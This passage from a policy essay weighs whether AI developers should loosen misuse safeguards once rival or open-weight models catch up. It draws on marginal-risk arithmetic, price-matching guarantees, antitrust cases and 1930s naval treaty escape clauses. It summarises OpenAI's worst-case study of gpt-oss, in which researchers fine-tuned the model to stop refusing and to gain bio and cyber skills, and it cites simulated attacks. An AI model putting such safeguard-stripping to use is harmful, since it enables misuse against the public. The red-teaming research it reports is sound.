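| Patching a software flaw | 3 | 3 months | None |
| A vaccine, at the speed of the first for Covid-19 | 11 | 11 months | 6 months |
| A law, at the speed of the EU AI Act | 39 | 39 months | 34 months |

The three-month figure for a patch is an assumption. The vaccine figure runs from publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation in Britain, and the legislation figure runs from the European Commission's proposal to the law's entry into force.

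Safeguards that cut exposure from 39 months to 34 remove five months, the same as in the vaccine case. If each month of exposure does the same expected harm, the safeguards prevent as much expected harm here as they do there.

Let *h* be the expected harm from an exposed month and *k* the cost of a month of safeguards, including lost revenue and legitimate users turned away. Before the open model arrives, safeguards are worth having if *h* is greater than *k*. Afterwards, they prevent only a share *r* of the harm, the part that arises because the closed model is more capable or easier to use than the open one. They are worth keeping until defenders have finished if *rh* is greater than *k*. If *h* is 10 and *k* is 2, for example, *r* must be above 20%.

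The case for relaxing is therefore strong once defenders have finished, or once the open model offers attackers nearly everything the closed one would. AISI's figures suggest the second condition can hold for older closed models. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model that got about as far as Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to impede the tests. An attacker who can get that result more cheaply from an open model has little reason to try to defeat Anthropic's filters.

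But by then Anthropic has newer models. An open model that matches a closed one from five months ago is a reason to loosen the safeguards on that older model, but gives little reason to loosen them on the current one. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction, since it lets the company adjust its requirements for a whole capability area.

The developer is also badly placed to make this calculation alone, because it bears all of *k* but only part of *h*. If it counts a tenth of the harm, it compares a harm of 1 with a *k* of 2 and would drop its safeguards even before any open model arrived.

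Defenders can use open models too, which might shorten *D*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If Papadatos is right, *D* will often be longer than the time it takes to write a patch, because hospitals also have to install it.

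### How OpenAI tested its own open model

OpenAI faced the same question in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model (train it further) until it reached the High threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

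The first question concerns absolute risk and the second marginal risk. To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, some of which required spotting errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

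OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High capability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often by a small margin. It was on a par with Kimi K2 on one test and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on another, and its clearest lead was on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work. In joint tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing.

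In cybersecurity, the altered model performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability, and the company released it.

Wallace and colleagues note several limitations of their comparison. They didn't fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make those models and overstated the danger gpt-oss adds. This made the decision to release it more cautious. But they may also have underestimated what a real attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because they used simple tools and fairly small training sets and didn't try restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run or adapt.

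Small marginal risks can add up here too. A series of open releases could move the frontier to High or even Critical capability without any single release making a clear jump. A test of whether a model has reached High capability would eventually stop such a series, but a test of marginal risk might never do so.

OpenAI did not need its relaxation clause for gpt-oss, because the model was below the threshold at which the stricter safeguards apply. The clause covers models above that threshold, which have already been identified as dangerous under the absolute test, so the decision to relax safeguards depends more on the comparison with rivals.

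### Which releases should count?

Suppose an outsider publishes an open-weight model much like Kimi K3. It is good at finding software flaws, poor at turning them into complete attacks, and of no help with biology. A drafter could choose among three rules for what A may do.

| Releases that count | What A may loosen | Restraint between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Any safeguard against misuse for hacking | Any outsider can end it |
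| Participants' only | Nothing | Survives if C's competition is bearable |
| Participants' in full, outsiders' only for the specific harm | Limits on finding flaws of the kind C's model already finds | Mostly survives |

OpenAI's clause is closest to the first rule, although it limits any change to one capability area. Cybersecurity alone is a broad area. Under this rule, a developer could use a model that never took full control of its target in 41 attempts to justify weaker protection on another that did so in 20 attempts.

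Counting only participants keeps the threat in place against the developers it can influence. The drawback is that A may keep refusing customers something anybody can download, with little benefit to the public once *r* is close to zero. A participant could also get around the clause by leaving the arrangement and then releasing its model as an outsider.

The third rule separates two reasons for having a clause that the first rule mixes together. A participant's release can justify retaliation, because participants read each other's policies and may change course. An outsider's release can't justify retaliation, but it does change what attackers can do, and the rule lets A respond only as far as that change warrants. The rule suits only dangers from misuse, where the marginal-risk argument is strongest.

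This rule requires good measurements of specific abilities, but developers don't have to make them all themselves. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the model, and the first joint results on Kimi K3 came out within a week of its launch, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. A developer that waits a few weeks for such results loses little when the gap lasts several months, and it keeps its safeguards in place while it waits.

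### Leaving outsiders to governments

Governments could instead respond to an outsider's release while other developers keep their safeguards unchanged. Governments can restrict developers in their own territory, negotiate with other governments and pay for defences. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. If China applied those rules to published weights, they would constrain Moonshot far more than OpenAI's policy can.

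American policy has done less about open models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web. Papadatos says the industry itself "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

A law that takes three years will come too late for an open model that arrives in five months, and no government can recall weights after people have copied them. Governments can still help defenders finish sooner. If public money cut the time for the vaccine in the table from 11 months to 8, exposure would fall from six months to three, provided that closed developers kept their safeguards in the meantime.

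With the earlier payoffs, A and B can put up with C's competition in the meantime only if it lowers each one's payoff by less than 2. But relaxing their safeguards might not win back the customers they lose. AISI lists other reasons to choose an open model, such as keeping data private, adapting the model, paying only for computing power and knowing that no provider can change or withdraw it. A customer who leaves OpenAI for those reasons will not return just because OpenAI has weakened its filters.

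## Price-matching guarantees as an analogy

Many shops promise to match any competitor's lower price. Economists have suspected since the early 1980s that these guarantees weaken competition, even though they look like a sign of it, because a rival gains little by cutting its price if the other shop immediately does the same. If weakening safeguards is like cutting a price, then a relaxation clause is like a price-matching guarantee, and the evidence on guarantees gives a hint of how well such clauses might work.

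### Two shops

Suppose two shops, A and B, buy kettles for £20 each, and 100 customers each want one. Each shop can charge £40 or £34. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows each shop's profit, with A's first.

| | B charges £40 | B charges £34 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges £40** | £1,000, £1,000 | £0, £1,400 |
| **A charges £34** | £1,400, £0 | £700, £700 |

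This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both shops charge £34.

Now suppose both promise to match any lower price. If A cuts its price to £34, B's customers get the same price without leaving B. A still sells 50 kettles and earns £700 instead of £1,000, so it has no reason to cut. Both shops charge £40, and the customers together pay £600 more than they would at £34, although the shops never spoke to each other.

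*Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop, 1982) uses payoffs in nearly the same proportions. Salop adds that a guarantee makes it easier to raise prices in the first place. If a shop raises its price to £40 before its rival does, it keeps its customers. The guarantee lets them pay the rival's price of £34 at the first shop until the rival follows, so the rival gains nothing by waiting.

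The same reasoning supports relaxation clauses for a reason unrelated to deterrence. A developer may be more willing to adopt strict safeguards before its rivals do if it knows it can loosen them if no rival follows.

### Related promises

*Preisgarantien im Kraftstoffmarkt* (Dewenter and Schwalbe, 2015) traces the analysis of these guarantees to Salop and to George Hay's 1982 work. Sellers make several related promises, and each has a rough equivalent in promises about safeguards.

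| Promise | What the seller undertakes | Nearest equivalent for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Price matching | To charge no more than a rival | A duty to relax as far as a rival has |
| Price beating | To charge less than a rival | A duty to relax further than a rival has |
| Meeting competition, in its "meet or release" form | To match a rival's offer to a customer under contract, or let the customer go | Permission to relax, as in OpenAI's clause |
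| Most-favoured customer | To give a customer the lowest price that any other customer gets | A rule that an exception for one customer applies to all |

The most-favoured-customer promise depends on the seller's own prices rather than a rival's. It discourages discounts because the seller has to extend each one to every customer with the promise. *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion* (Cooper, 1986) shows that, in a model with two sellers, at least one would choose to offer the promise because it lets both charge more. *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses* (Schnitzer, 1994) finds that meet-or-release clauses have more potential to restrict competition than most-favoured-customer promises.

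According to Salop, a seller might combine promises because a seller with only a most-favoured-customer clause may ignore a rival's discount to a few buyers. Matching it would mean cutting the price for everyone. A developer that could respond only by weakening safeguards for all its users might likewise ignore a rival that sold an unfiltered model to a few large clients.

### Why guarantees may fail to keep prices up

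Suppose that claiming the lower price is a hassle that each of B's customers would pay £1 to avoid. If A cuts its price to £39.50, they won't bother making a claim to save 50p, so they buy from A. A's profit rises to £1,950. B then has to cut its own price, and the two shops undercut each other in small steps as if neither had promised anything. Hviid and Shaffer's *Hassle costs* shows that in a symmetric market, even a tiny hassle of this kind prevents guarantees from raising prices at all. Guarantees can support monopoly prices only if matching is automatic.

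In *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders*, Trost (2016) replies that this result assumes firms set their prices simultaneously. If one firm sets its price first and the other responds, guarantees can raise prices despite small hassle costs. AI developers release models at different times and can see what has already come out, which is closer to Trost's case.

For OpenAI, the hassle is having to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done. A rival could weaken its safeguards slightly and keep whatever it gains, provided that OpenAI can't confirm the change or the safeguards still count as comparable. A relaxation clause may therefore deter a flagrant breach but not a gradual decline.

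Price-beating promises can also stop price matching from keeping prices high. Suppose B posts a price of £40 and matches any lower posted price, while A posts £41 but promises to beat any lower posted price by £1. Customers pay A £39, and B's guarantee does not apply because A's posted price is higher. Kenneth Corts argued in 1995 that such promises can restore competition. High prices can return if the guarantees cover the final price customers pay.

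A developer's published policy is like a posted price, and its practice is like the final price. If rivals respond only to each other's published policies, a developer can undercut them by publishing strict rules and enforcing them loosely. OpenAI's trigger avoids this in principle, because it depends on a rival's practice.

Shops can also have reasons other than keeping prices up for offering price-matching guarantees. A shop may use one to charge full price to customers who never compare prices and less to those who do. *Consumer heterogeneity and competitive price-matching guarantees* argues that this encourages loyal customers to look at rivals' prices, which can strengthen competition overall.

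Alternatively, a guarantee may signal to customers that a shop has low costs, because a shop with higher costs could not afford to make the same promise. Dewenter and Schwalbe list demanding conditions for this, including that price information is costly to get and that enough informed customers claim the lower price. A developer with unusually cheap safeguards could prove it better by promising never to relax them.

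### What happened to prices

Salop reports an early laboratory experiment by Grether and Plott, who compared simulated markets with and without three practices: most-favoured-customer clauses, public price lists and advance notice of price increases. The three together raised prices significantly, but the experiment had too few sessions to measure the effect of each. Dewenter and Schwalbe cite later experiments, including *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, as further evidence that guarantees tend to raise prices.

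Evidence from real shops is more mixed. Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer (2004), in *On the Incidence and Variety of Low-Price Guarantees*, collected 515 guarantees from newspaper advertisements in 37 American metropolitan areas. Most did not seem to be devices for keeping prices up, partly because they tended to cover only rivals' advertised prices.

In an earlier paper, *Promises to match or beat the competition* (2000), the same economists estimated that a tyre cost about $4, or 10%, more where every retailer advertised a guarantee than where none did. A retailer's own guarantee made no significant difference. The guarantees may not have caused the higher prices, since retailers may offer them where prices are already high. Mamadehussene's *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees* used a model of the tyre market to estimate what prices would have been without guarantees,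 and found that the guarantees raised prices by 1% to 8%.

Two German petrol chains provide a closer test of hassle costs. From April 2015, HEM matched the lowest price within five kilometres, but customers had to find that price in an app and show a barcode at the till. In May, Shell promised its loyalty-card holders that they would pay at most 2 cents a litre more than at the cheapest of ten nearby branded stations, and it applied the discount automatically.

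Dewenter and Schwalbe compared each chain with other stations, using about 8 million daily observations. HEM's petrol prices fell by about half a cent a litre. Shell's rose by 0.7 cents in a simple comparison, and by 2.4 to 2.8 cents after adjustment for oil prices and fixed differences between stations and days. The theory of hassle costs predicts this difference between the chains. The size of Shell's increase is less certain, because the estimate depends heavily on the method, and the data end eight weeks after the guarantee began.

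*Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (Cabral, Duerr and colleagues, 2021) studied how the increase spread in western Germany. On 24 June, 150 of the 254 stations of Aral, Shell's largest competitor, raised their prices by 3 cents at 12:01. Within three hours, 168 of the 189 Shell stations followed, and other chains joined over the next weeks. Aral had no guarantee, but Shell's could have made the increase safer for all the chains. A station that kept its price low would win fewer customers from Shell, because card holders could get nearly the same price at Shell.

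If this explanation is right, the guarantee should matter most for stations close to a Shell. Among stations whose prices Shell had promised to track, being one standard deviation closer to a Shell raised the probability of a midday price increase by about 5 percentage points. Distance from an Aral station had no significant effect on that probability. Early-afternoon prices at the average station were about 2 cents higher. Cabral and colleagues had no local figures for card membership, so they used distance from a Shell station as a substitute, which makes the evidence for their mechanism less direct.

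A 2-cent increase is only a little over 1% of the price of a litre, but large compared with a petrol station's profit margin. It followed a guarantee that applied automatically, in a market where rivals could see each other's prices. A safety clause without those advantages would probably have a weaker effect.

### From prices to safeguards

The analogy supports reading a relaxation clause as a promise of restraint if matching is automatic, quick and harmful to whoever relaxes first. In the kettle example, B has to respond before A has had its advantage for 43% of the period, which is the same kind of limit as the one on the response lag. Shell's guarantee easily meets such a limit, but OpenAI's clause is optional and has no deadline.

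Neither Shell nor OpenAI promises a full match. Shell's price can be up to 2 cents higher than its rival's, and OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival. Cabral and colleagues cite Pollak's argument that a guarantee with a markup can facilitate collusion as effectively as an exact match. The requirement to stay more protective might therefore only slightly weaken OpenAI's threat to lower its safeguards in response to a rival, provided that customers care little about the remaining difference in safeguards.

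A customer can claim a matched price, and a court can enforce the contract. Salop points out that this makes the threat to match credible, and that under a meet-or-release clause buyers also tell the seller about rivals' discounts. No customer can require OpenAI to relax its safeguards. OpenAI could make its threat more credible by making the response automatic, but it would then have to weaken its safeguards even when that was dangerous, whereas a shop that matches a price loses only money.

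Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time, and apps publish the prices, so rivals can see them. AI developers have no comparable register of safeguards. Salop also notes that tacit agreements become harder to reach when they cover product design and service as well as price. Safeguards consist almost entirely of such non-price details.

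Shell can raise its price again the day after a cut, but a developer can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Evidence from a recent German rule suggests that this difference could make developers slower to relax their safety rules in the first place. Since April 2026, German petrol stations have been free to cut prices at any time but may raise them only once a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. One possible reason is that a price cut is less tempting when a station can't reverse it until the next noon.

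The fixed time may also have helped stations coordinate their increases. The study, by the Düsseldorf institute DICE and the research centre ZEW, covered only two weeks before and after the change (DICE, 2026). Even if irreversibility discourages the first cut, it makes responding to a false alarm much worse.

High prices help sellers at their customers' expense, so customers benefit from a price war. The public, however, is harmed when AI developers match each other's cuts to safeguards. A matching mechanism that worries competition authorities when petrol stations use it could therefore be desirable among AI developers, because it could sustain restraint, but its failure would also do more harm.

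This reversal also applies to newcomers. LexBlog's *Lowest price guarantees* (2012) summarises a warning from Britain's Office of Fair Trading that guarantees can stop a small competitor from attracting customers with lower prices. Similarly, a start-up planning to sell a less restricted model might stay out of the market if it expected OpenAI to relax in response. Its staying out would be good for safety if it were careless.

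### When restraint looks like collusion

Competition law may treat joint restraint with suspicion even when its purpose is safety. The best-known American case about price promises concerned Ethyl and Du Pont, the main makers of the lead compounds then used in petrol. The Federal Trade Commission accused the industry of weakening competition through practices including most-favoured-customer clauses and advance notice of price increases. Salop, who worked on the case at the commission, writes that all the accused companies also used meet-or-release clauses, but that the complaint did not cover them.

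In 1984 a federal appeals court set aside the Federal Trade Commission's order in *Du Pont v. FTC*. Because the companies had adopted the practices without an agreement, the court held that the commission needed some other sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. A developer that wrote a relaxation clause without consulting its competitors could defend itself similarly, because it has an obvious business reason not to pay for safeguards that no longer protect anyone.

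The clause could still become evidence of an agreement. Salop notes that some courts call practices that help competitors coordinate "plus factors", which can support the inference that companies acting alike had agreed to do so. If several developers published matching clauses and then all slowed down, a plaintiff could argue that they had used the clauses to coordinate. That argument would become more plausible the more reliably the clauses sustained restraint.

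A good purpose does not always protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. When durum wheat was scarce, American macaroni makers agreed to fix the proportion of it in their products, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1965. Salop describes the agreement as a way for the makers to avoid bidding against each other for the better wheat, but adds that the court did not carefully weigh its possible benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. An agreement between AI developers to delay models could face the same objection, because it would restrict competition on the ground that competition is dangerous.

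On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement of this kind, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claim that the companies' leaders made the illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

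In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, distinguish publishing evidence about safeguards from discussing release dates with a rival. Such guidance would help Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Anthropic's conditional-restraint clauses require strong evidence about competitors, which gives it more reason to talk to them. But it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, from suing.

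## Escape and withdrawal clauses in treaties

Governments can agree on joint restraint without fear of antitrust law, and they have long had to decide what happens if another country refuses to hold back. Their treaties use escape clauses, which let a party exceed a limit and stay in the treaty, and withdrawal clauses, which let it leave. OpenAI's relaxation clause is an escape clause that the company wrote for itself. Its closest precedents are in two naval treaties from the 1930s, which let the parties exceed their limits if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened them.

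### The first escalator clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that Britain, the United States and Japan could keep. France and Italy did not accept such limits, and Britain feared that their rivalry in the Mediterranean would leave it short of ships. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three powers therefore added Article 21 as an afterthought, and it soon became known as the escalator clause.

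Article 21 applied if an outsider's new ships materially affected a party's security "in the opinion of that Party". The party had to tell the others how much tonnage it would add, in which categories and why. It could then go ahead at once, but the others could make a proportionate increase in the same categories. The text is available in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive of newspapers and official papers.

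That last provision gave countries a reason not to use the clause, because if one added destroyers to counter an outsider, its two treaty partners would add destroyers too. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, writes that Britain did not invoke the clause as the French and Italian fleets grew, for fear of upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan.

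In July 1936 Britain invoked it. Countries not bound by the limits had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe, and Britain wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed. Britain had first hoped to arrange this through friendly negotiation, but the United States preferred a formal invocation and reserved the right to a proportionate increase, as Hull's telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* records.

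By September the United States had decided, "very reluctantly", to keep 40,000 extra tons. Japan put its share at 28,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*, but had only 11,059 tons of old destroyers to keep, so it proposed to make up the difference mostly with submarines. Article 21 did not allow that, since Britain had increased only destroyers. Bingham reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* that British officials could not see how Japan had arrived at its figure of 15,598 tons, though the practical consequences did not greatly alarm them.

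In December the United States got round the problem by telling Japan that it could keep the submarines if it invoked Article 21 itself, and that Japan would be "the sole judge" of whether its security required them, according to *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*. A threat from submarines in Europe had therefore led, through steps the treaty permitted, to a larger submarine fleet in the Pacific. The New Zealand Herald suspected that the Americans and Japanese were really worried about each other and were taking advantage of Britain's decision.

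The episode shows how relaxation can spread from an outsider through all the parties to an agreement. But the tonnages were small and the limits were due to expire on 31 December 1936, so nobody had much reason to protect them.

### What the 1936 treaty allowed

After Japan walked out of the talks on a replacement treaty, the United States, France and most of the British Empire signed one on 25 March 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage but restricted the size and guns of each ship until the end of 1942. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches.

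The limit on guns had an unusually clear trigger. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the limit would rise from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty had not agreed to the lower figure by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan, one of those parties, did not agree, and the limit rose. The parties did not have to judge anyone's intentions, and they knew in advance how far the standard would fall.

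Article 25, the new escalator clause, left more to the parties' judgement. It applied if a country outside the treaty "authorised, constructed or acquired" a ship beyond the limits. Each party could then depart from the limits as far as it considered necessary for its security. A party doing so had to state the extent of the departure and its reasons, consult the others on keeping departures to a minimum, and wait three months. After that, unless the parties agreed otherwise, every party, including those that had not asked to depart, was free of the limits for the rest of the treaty's life.

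Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances, but it let a party alter only its building programme for the current year. A party could not justify the change by citing another party's construction within the limits. Hall still thought these clauses offered loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through".

### Japan's undisclosed battleships

By early 1938 there were reports that Japan was building battleships of 43,000 or 46,000 tons. On 5 February Britain, the United States and France asked Japan for information. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February and warned that Britain would treat silence or an inadequate answer as confirmation. According to Hansard (1938), the record of British parliamentary debates, Japan refused on 12 February. In its reply, in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan denied that secrecy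 implied a breach of the limits and offered instead to discuss the total size of fleets.

Japan had in fact laid down the Yamato on 4 November 1937 and a sister ship, the Musashi, on 29 March 1938. Each displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

The treaty powers could not prove that any Japanese ship exceeded the limits. The US Secretary of State, Hull (1938), admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one, and France had not been able to confirm the reports either. Moffat, in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, describes a dispute in Washington over which article to use. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the naval conference, wanted to use Article 26 because he thought the government could not certify that Japan had authorised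 or built such ships. The US Navy wanted Article 25, which would lift the limits until 1942.

The United States eventually accepted Article 25. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull suggested explaining that Japan's refusal left the parties no choice but to accept the reports. According to Papers Past's *Naval Force*, Britain used much the same reasoning in its note invoking the clause, and the note was public by 1 April.

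Their inference was correct, and the reports had greatly understated the size of the ships. A requirement like OpenAI's to "rigorously confirm" the facts might have held the three powers to 35,000 tons while Japan built ships almost twice as large. But treating silence as proof could penalise a country that had kept to the limits. Japanese naval circles defended the secrecy as indispensable for a weaker navy, which would have been a reasonable motive even if Japan had nothing to hide.

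Japan also had a chance to prevent the escalation. Its ambassador in London had asked what assurances would be enough. According to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, Britain wanted a statement that Japan was not building or planning ships beyond the limits, figures for its largest tonnages and guns, and warning of any change. Japan could have received similar information in return. British officials preferred to invoke the clause first and use the three-month wait for talks, but Japan did not give the assurances.

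### Did the clause save the treaty?

The three months of consultation changed American policy. In March Hull had rejected any new upper limit on battleships. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that British and French officials argued at a meeting on 12 April that even a high limit would be better than none. France feared that other European powers would otherwise build larger ships, and Britain needed a definite figure for its parallel treaties with Germany and the Soviet Union. On 3 May Hull accepted a limit of 45,000 tons. When Britain pressed for a lower one, Hull offered a choice between that figure and no limit for anyone, but acknowledged that the United States would accept any limit largely because of Britain's arguments.

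On 30 June the three powers signed a protocol that raised the tonnage limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. Hansard records that Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit, signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day, and intended for the time being to build nothing above 40,000 tons. Italy joined in December.

The clause therefore kept some form of the treaty in force. The limit rose by 29%, although the Japanese ships exceeded the old limit by about 80%. The parties also avoided the unlimited freedom that Article 25 would have given them, and Britain held itself to a lower limit than the new one.

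It is harder to show that the new limit restrained anyone. Hull wrote that the United States had chosen 45,000 tons after studying its own needs, and the Iowa-class battleships it designed that year were about that size. Germany, which had also agreed to limits, was already building the Bismarck at about 41,000 tons while declaring it at 35,000, even as the other parties worried about a country outside the agreement. Hall concludes that the naval agreements of the later 1930s had no effect on their signatories' behavior.

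The protocol lasted 14 months. Britain suspended the treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany, according to the U.S. State Department (1939). France followed a week later. The United States, which was not at war, suspended its obligations on 2 October because several other parties had suspended theirs, as Hull (1939) explained in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*.

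On this evidence, the clause did more to coordinate the move to a looser limit than to prolong restraint. It did not deter Japan, which had already decided to build. It also had no way to restore the old limit, so the parties would have remained free to build larger ships even if Japan had scrapped the Yamato. And the party that wanted the most freedom set the new limit, much as the least careful developer sets the level in the ratchet example.

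### Leaving altogether

Exit clauses are common in treaties. In a random sample of 234 agreements, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that most allow withdrawal, but far fewer contain escape clauses. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. An exit clause in OpenAI's policy is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of bad faith.

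Nuclear treaties use a standard withdrawal clause. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has the same test and notice period, but a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and identify the events.

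The test ban's negotiators were thinking partly of China and France, which had not agreed to stop testing. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964, and both countries went on testing there for years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty anyway. They could still test underground, so an outsider's tests gave them little reason to leave. An outsider's conduct is less likely to end an agreement if the parties can meet their main needs within it.

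A notice period can give diplomats time to find a settlement, but only while both sides want one. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, on 12 March 1993. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, and an agreement the next year froze its plutonium programme. When that agreement broke down, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

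The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it. The 1972 treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and President George W. Bush argued that the United States now needed such defences against terrorists and hostile states that were not parties. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. Russia called the decision a mistake. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never entered into force. But the withdrawal did not end the two countries' cooperation, as they had signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads in May.

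The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended over an alleged violation. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Europe.

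The treaty provided no way to settle the argument. Its inspections had ended in 2001, and the commission that handled disputes consisted of the parties themselves. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display, but American officials stayed away because a missile's range can't be measured by looking at it. In February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia immediately suspended its own obligations. The treaty ended on 2 August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

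NATO governments supported the American finding, so it was more than a pretext. But American officials had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. When a party has several reasons to leave and is the only judge of its own evidence, outsiders can't tell which reason led it to leave. A developer that accuses a rival of poor safeguards while losing customers to it would face the same suspicion about its motives.

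Russia then promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, a commitment that resembles a conditional-restraint clause. NATO did not find the promise credible because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American deployments. Without inspections, the promise had done little to persuade either side that the other was holding back.

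### Temporary relief in trade

Trade agreements offer more examples of parties that depart from their obligations and then return. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, signed in 1947, lets a country restrict imports of a product if an unforeseen surge causes or threatens serious injury to domestic producers. The restriction, called a safeguard, may go only as far as necessary to prevent or repair the injury. If the country does not reach an agreement with the exporting countries it harms, they may withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value.

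Governments often avoided this by pressing exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, in force since 1995, banned such arrangements and made official safeguards easier to use. A public authority must investigate and publish its findings before a definitive safeguard begins. A safeguard can last four years, or eight if the country shows that it is still necessary, with longer periods for developing countries. The country must gradually loosen any safeguard that lasts more than a year. Exporters usually cannot retaliate in the first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

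In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30% on steel, which it planned to keep for three years. The European Union and others complained, and in November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the tariffs broke WTO rules. That freed the European Union to retaliate early, and it had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December, after 21 months. American companies that used steel had also lobbied against them, so the ruling was not the only reason he lifted them.

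A later case is less encouraging. In March 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on most imported steel, this time on grounds of national security, which it claimed it alone could judge. Unlike the safeguard rules, that route required no proof of injury to producers and set no expiry date. A WTO panel ruled against the tariff in 2022, and the United States rejected the ruling. The Appellate Body could not hear its appeal, having lost its quorum in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

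An escape clause that carries a penalty, a time limit and independent review works only if the parties have no easier way to avoid their commitments. OpenAI already has an easier way in its ordinary test of whether safeguards are sufficient.

### Why an escape should cost something

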